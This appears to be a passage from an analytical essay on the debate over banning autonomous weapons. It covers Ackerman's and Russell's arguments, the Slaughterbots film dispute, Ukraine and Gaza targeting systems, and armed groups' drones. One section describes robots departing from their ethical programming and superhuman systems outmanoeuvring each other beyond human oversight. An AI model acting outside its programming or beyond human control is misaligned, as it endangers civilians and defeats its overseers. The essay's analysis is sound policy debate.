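Robots would not be the first weapons to keep the attacker safe, but they could still reduce the attacker's risk considerably. Missiles can destroy a building, but governments need infantry to search a village or hold a city. The prospect of dead soldiers is a large part of why governments hesitate to send them. Robots that could do the work of infantry would remove that reason to hesitate.

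Kyle Bogosian, who writes as a soldier, objected on the Effective Altruism Forum that the same reasoning would count against body armour and medics. He found it a little gross to want ordinary soldiers to die so that politicians will be more reluctant to fight. He is right that saving soldiers can't be a fault in itself, and a full count of lives should include theirs. But an army with body armour can still expect many casualties, so armour probably affects a government's decision to fight much less than an army of machines would. Nobody knows how large the difference is, but if robots were only 5 percent safer than soldiers, even a small difference could cancel the gain.

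### Robots that depart from their programming

George Dvorsky, the signatory who answered Ackerman in Gizmodo, worried about robots that do not stay within their ethical programming. He was thinking of AI systems more intelligent than people, which would try to outwit each other too fast for anyone to follow. People could only watch, and could hardly predict whether the outcome would benefit even the countries that owned the systems.

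The objection applies even to machines that aren't superhuman. In 2012 Ackerman described an autonomous robot as simply working through logic in a way a human told it to. That fairly describes a program made of explicit rules, such as his questions about the target's weapon. But engineers train the software that recognises people and guns on large numbers of examples, and nobody writes out the rules it ends up applying. The software can fail in situations unlike its examples, and such situations are common in war. Walsh also worried that hackers can make any computer we know of behave in ways its owners don't want.

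As Ackerman proposed, an army could correct every robot at once, which is a real advantage over soldiers. But the robots would also share faults, so a thousand of them might misread the same gesture on the same morning, when a soldier's misreading would be a single mistake. The number of people killed before the fault is corrected would depend on whether the army is checking for errors and how quickly it notices them.

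### Enforcing ethics without a ban

Ackerman wanted ethical robots because he thought nobody could enforce a ban. But someone would have to enforce the ethics as well, and that seems harder. To catch a state breaking a ban, inspectors have to find a prohibited weapon, while for an ethical standard they would also have to test how the weapon treats civilians and make sure nobody altered its software after they left. In the example of the city, changing a single number in a file might make the difference between 99 civilians and 990.

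Ackerman could reply that many armies would comply without inspectors, because a robot that can't tell people apart also endangers its own side, and because some governments do try to obey the law of war. *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, a policy paper that also opposes a ban, recommends special reliability standards for distinction and proportionality, and legal standards that make it possible to assign responsibility. States might accept such standards more readily than a ban because they would give up less.

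That makes Ackerman's position coherent, but only for states that already make some effort to spare civilians. A government that would ignore a ban to kill civilians deliberately would also ignore the ethical standards, so such governments are as much a reason to give up on the standards as on a ban.

### Evidence from recent wars

Nobody has yet been able to test the humanitarian argument directly, because there is no confirmed use of an autonomous weapon in battle from which to calculate a rate of civilian deaths. The existing evidence comes from piloted drones and from software that helps people choose targets.

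Walsh cited the Drone Papers, leaked American documents suggesting that nearly nine out of ten people killed by drone strikes were not the intended target. He expected the figure to be much worse once a computer replaced the person making the final decision. That prediction doesn't follow from the figure, which covers five months of one operation in Afghanistan and counts everyone killed except the intended target, including other fighters. If anything, the figure helps Ackerman, because it shows that human control doesn't guarantee precision.

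The war in Ukraine gives less support to Ackerman's confidence in sensors. UN human rights monitors reported that short-range drones caused more civilian casualties there in January 2025 than any other weapon, and over a quarter of civilian deaths. Most of these drones carry cameras, and their pilots can often see whom they are about to hit. Better sensors don't protect civilians if the pilot is careless or means to kill them.

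In April 2024, +972 Magazine published an account by Israeli intelligence officers of Lavender, a system that marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said it was wrong in about 10 percent of cases and they often spent only about 20 seconds on each name. They also said that early in the war the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. The Israeli military disputed the account and said analysts verify targets independently. If the officers are right, the number of civilian deaths permitted probably mattered more than the error rate, and a robot that never misidentified anyone could have operated under the same limit.

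The deadliest recent example is from the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reported that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026).

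Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, June 2026). If a human did decide, the Minab strike was not a test of an autonomous weapon.

It is still relevant to the number of attacks. A thousand targets in a day is one about every 86 seconds. Many people can check targets at once, but each additional target is another chance to miss an outdated record. A weapon with its own cameras might have detected the children and broken off the attack, but one that relied on the same records would have hit the same school.

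## Whether the problem is the weapon or the people who use it

Press reports blame the Minab strike on outdated intelligence and ignored warnings, which are human failures. Ackerman thought people were at fault for the harm done by weapons in general. He wrote, in a passage that Vice reprinted, that banning a technology won't help "if the problem is the willingness of humans to use technology for evil", and that blaming technology for our decisions is "at best counterproductive". He added that some technologies developed to kill people later led to great achievements, such as nuclear power and riding a ballistic missile into space.

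Russell doesn't blame the machines either. In his 2022 essay for Issues in Science and Technology, he called the name "killer robots" misleading, as Ackerman had, and wrote that an autonomous weapon has no evil intent. He compared it to a chess program. People write the program and start it, but they don't choose its moves, and it soon reaches positions nobody has seen before. Whoever launches an autonomous weapon likewise can't know what its camera will pick up. Some campaigners conclude that nobody would be accountable for an atrocity. Supporters of the weapons answer that the law already covers criminal intent and criminal negligence by the people who launch an attack.

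Even if the supporters are right that a person is always to blame, a ban could still make sense. Governments restrict the sale of poisons even though a poisoner is fully responsible for a murder. The people to blame may also include those who designed and sold the weapon. Russell reports that some computer scientists protest that they can't control how others use their inventions. He answers that doing nothing is a vote for continued development.

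### What a ban can do without changing motives

Ackerman's conclusion doesn't follow, because making people less willing to cause harm isn't the only way to reduce it. Harm also depends on what willing people are able to do. Suppose 100 people each want to commit a massacre, and each would kill 5 people with ordinary weapons or 500 with autonomous ones. If all of them get autonomous weapons, 50,000 people die. A ban that keeps the weapons from 90 of them, but leaves all 100 as murderous as before, reduces the deaths by 89 percent, to 5,450 (90 × 5 plus 10 × 500).

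The open letter relies on this kind of reasoning. Its signatories expected a treaty to prevent the arms race that would supply warlords, not to reform the warlords. But the benefit of a ban depends on how much deadlier the weapons make each attacker. If autonomous weapons raised the number of victims per attacker from 5 to 6, even a perfect ban would save only 100 people out of 600.

Ackerman's peaceful examples don't rule out such a ban. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons but protects their right to build nuclear power stations. In *A Few Thoughts on “Killer Robots”*, a post on the robotics blog Robotistry responding to the 2015 exchange, the blogger accepts bans on particular applications but doubts that this one would work. The blogger argues that no physical property separates a dangerous robot from a safe one, since a self-driving car becomes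 a weapon if its software aims for pedestrians instead of avoiding them. On this view, a ban wouldn't stop people from building armed robots, just as the landmine ban doesn't stop them from making roadside bombs. This objection is serious, because roadside bombs killed thousands of people in Iraq and Afghanistan. It shows that a ban would leave some of the danger in place, but it doesn't establish how much.

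The ethicist Patrick Lin found it hard to imagine how a ban could be achieved, but he rejected Ackerman's claim that technology itself is never the problem. "Sometimes, you can't separate the technology from its use," he told Gizmodo. He gave nuclear weapons as a counterexample, because he considers them inherently indiscriminate and impossible to use in a morally defensible way.

Lin was not sure that killer robots belong in the same category. The comparison is awkward, since the signatories fear autonomous weapons largely because they could be selective, and some uses seem defensible, such as attacking a warship far from any civilians. Kerr's view that machines should never decide who dies would make the weapon itself wrong, but someone who rejects that view needs another reason for a ban.

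### The argument from scale

Russell's reason is that one person could launch a large number of autonomous weapons. A rifle needs someone to aim it, so an attacker who wants ten times as many victims in the same time needs roughly ten times as many accomplices. Remotely piloted drones have a similar limit. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked Russian air bases with 117 drones hidden in trucks, and President Zelensky said that each drone had its own pilot. With autonomous weapons, the number of victims would instead depend on how many weapons the attacker could obtain.

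The need for accomplices has limited mass murder, though often only weakly. The political scientist Scott Straus estimated that between 175,000 and 210,000 people took part in the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, which killed at least half a million. Its organisers had to persuade or force them to take part. With enough autonomous weapons, a small group could attempt the same crime. Ackerman is right that a weapon doesn't make anyone evil, but it can change how many willing participants a massacre requires.

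In Russell's scenario, a swarm of small drones could kill every male between 12 and 60 in a city, or every member of a religious group, and leave the city standing. He calls such swarms "cheap, selective, scalable weapons of mass destruction". A bomber crew can already kill thousands, but bombs kill whoever is nearby and destroy the buildings too. Russell also worries that a war could grow from ten deaths to a hundred thousand without crossing an obvious threshold, whereas the first use of a nuclear weapon would be unmistakable.

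The Modern War Institute's *Swarms of Mass Destruction* proposes classifying armed, fully autonomous swarms as weapons of mass destruction because they can exceed any threshold for mass casualties. That reason is weak on its own, because enough rifles could do the same. The case for the label depends on whether anyone could acquire enough drones and get them past a city's defences.

Russell used the argument from scale in Geneva in 2015, hoping to appeal to governments' self-interest rather than to higher principles. The Cuban, Pakistani and Venezuelan ambassadors liked his presentation, but the American and British delegates did not. If he is right about cost, the Americans and British had more reason to worry than they realised, because cheap weapons of mass destruction would reduce the advantage they get from expensive ones.

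By 2022 Russell had come to regard the campaign's focus on accidental targeting as "a strategic mistake", although it had helped to bring about the CCW's first discussion in 2014. He thought both sides had paid too much attention to accuracy and too little to how autonomous weapons would change warfare, the balance of power and people's right to security. His logic seems right, since better software weakens the objection that robots will hit the wrong people but makes the selective massacre he fears easier. The disadvantage of arguing from massacre by swarm is that it is still a forecast, whereas accidental killings happen in every war. Russell's own example of actual use, the reported Kargu attacks in Libya, involved deliberate strikes on retreating fighters and nothing close to mass destruction.

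### The dispute over "Slaughterbots"

After Geneva, Russell decided that the public needed to see the danger. In 2017 he and the effects company Space Digital helped make a short film, *Slaughterbots*, with funding from the Future of Life Institute. In one storyline, an arms manufacturer's chief executive demonstrates tiny drones that hunt selected victims. In the other, unknown attackers use them against the US Congress and against students in several countries. When the film premiered at the CCW that November, the Russian ambassador angrily told Russell that such weapons were science fiction and could not exist for another 25 or 30 years.

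Callender (2017), in *Why the Effort to Ban "Killer Robots" in Warfare Is Misguided*, revived Ackerman's argument, writing that the film's real villains were the humans who used the robots for terrorism. In The Daily Signal's version, he called a ban "symbolic at best" because it would bind lawful nations while rogue states and armed groups built the weapons anyway. He is right about the villains, but in the film they can kill so many people only because a company has already developed and manufactured the drones, something a treaty might prevent.

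Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made a more detailed case against the film. He had led the Pentagon working group behind the 2012 directive that reassured Ackerman. In *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), which appeared in IEEE Spectrum, Scharre wrote that the film worked well as propaganda but "fails miserably" as an argument for a ban. He agreed that the technology existed. According to the excerpts in Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), he objected to four other assumptions:

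- Governments will mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- No effective defence against them exists.
- Governments can't keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists are capable of large, coordinated attacks.

The first assumption is stronger than the campaigners need. An army could order a million small drones for ordinary battles, and some of them could still reach the black market. Whether governments could prevent this depends on the kind of weapon. They have kept terrorists from getting nuclear weapons but not Kalashnikovs, and a small, cheap drone would be more like a Kalashnikov.

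Scharre wrote that "something as simple as chicken wire" could defeat the drones in the film. The war in Ukraine has partly vindicated him, since both armies have hung nets over roads to stop small drones. But drones have still killed large numbers of people there, and a city can't put all its inhabitants under nets. Choussat (2026), who takes seriously the prospect of drones as weapons of mass destruction, also stresses the limits of counterdrone technology. A defence that stops most of the drones in an attack would be good enough against a dozen but perhaps not against ten thousand.

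Scharre doubts the case for a treaty because, he wrote, the technology for turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons was "already too ubiquitous to stop". He compared it to the cars that terrorists drive into crowds. So a treaty could not stop home-made weapons, and it would be unnecessary for military ones if governments can guard their arsenals.

Russell, Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre and Ariel Conn answered Scharre point by point within weeks. Russell had already given the best response to this dilemma in an interview with Crowder (2017) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. He distinguished a one-off device from a mass-produced weapon. Scharre's comparison with cars applies to the one-off device. A treaty can't stop someone from building one, but it might stop companies from making weapons by the million, which is what the argument from scale is about.

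In a second article, on 2 February 2018, Scharre thanked the four for their reply. As CNAS summarises it, the two sides agreed about what was technically feasible and disagreed about how people and institutions would react. In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), Scharre also expected armed groups to launch more and larger drone attacks, with more autonomy and eventually in swarms. He thought it unlikely that the attacks would reach a scale at which people could reasonably call the drones weapons of mass destruction.

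### Armed groups and their drones

Scharre has been right so far about the spread of drones. By 2018, as he told an audience at the Carnegie Council, Islamic State had built crude armed drones and used them against American troops and others in Iraq and Syria. In 2025 JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate, attacked soldiers in Mali and Burkina Faso with modified commercial drones. In Colombia that August, a drone attack on a police helicopter killed at least 12 officers, and the president blamed dissidents from the former rebel army FARC.

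These attacks support Ackerman's argument about access. The groups did not need an arms factory, and a ban on autonomous weapons would not have covered their drones, because people flew them by remote control. Walsh had conceded in The Conversation in 2015 that the technology for an armed quadcopter was almost available to buy.

Some groups have also used drones without pilots. Early in 2018 attackers sent 13 home-made drones against a Russian air base in Syria, and War on the Rocks reported that satellite navigation guided them to a target chosen in advance. The drones that struck Saudi oil facilities in 2019 were probably similar, according to Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind*. These drones were not autonomous weapons, because people selected the targets before launch, as they do with cruise missiles, which the open letter also excludes from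 autonomous weapons. An armed group can therefore already attack buildings without a pilot for each drone, but to hunt people, who move, it would need either pilots or weapons that find their own targets.

There is no confirmed case of an armed group or an army using such weapons. States and manufacturers seem unwilling to say whether the best-known incidents count, according to *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2026), a paper from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs. The lack of a confirmed case does little to support either side's argument. Armed groups may be unable to get the software, or may see little need for it while pilots are easy to train. Choussat wrote in July 2026 that most of the necessary technology already exists, so armed groups may not lack the software for long.

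Armed groups have usually launched a few drones at a time, occasionally dozens, while Ukraine produced more than two million in 2024, by its government's count. Ukraine had a state budget and a large industry working on little else, and no terrorist group has anything comparable. This supports the case for a treaty, because a group that wanted a million autonomous weapons would probably have to get them from someone else's factory. But much of Ukraine's output came from small workshops using civilian parts, many of them Chinese, so the factories that would need monitoring under a treaty may not look like arms factories.

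Software is a harder problem for the treaty's supporters because copying it doesn't require a factory. If an army's program for selecting human targets leaked, a group could install it on the drones it already had and would no longer need a pilot for each one. The number of drones would still limit the attack, but a group with 200 drones and 10 pilots could use all 200 at once.
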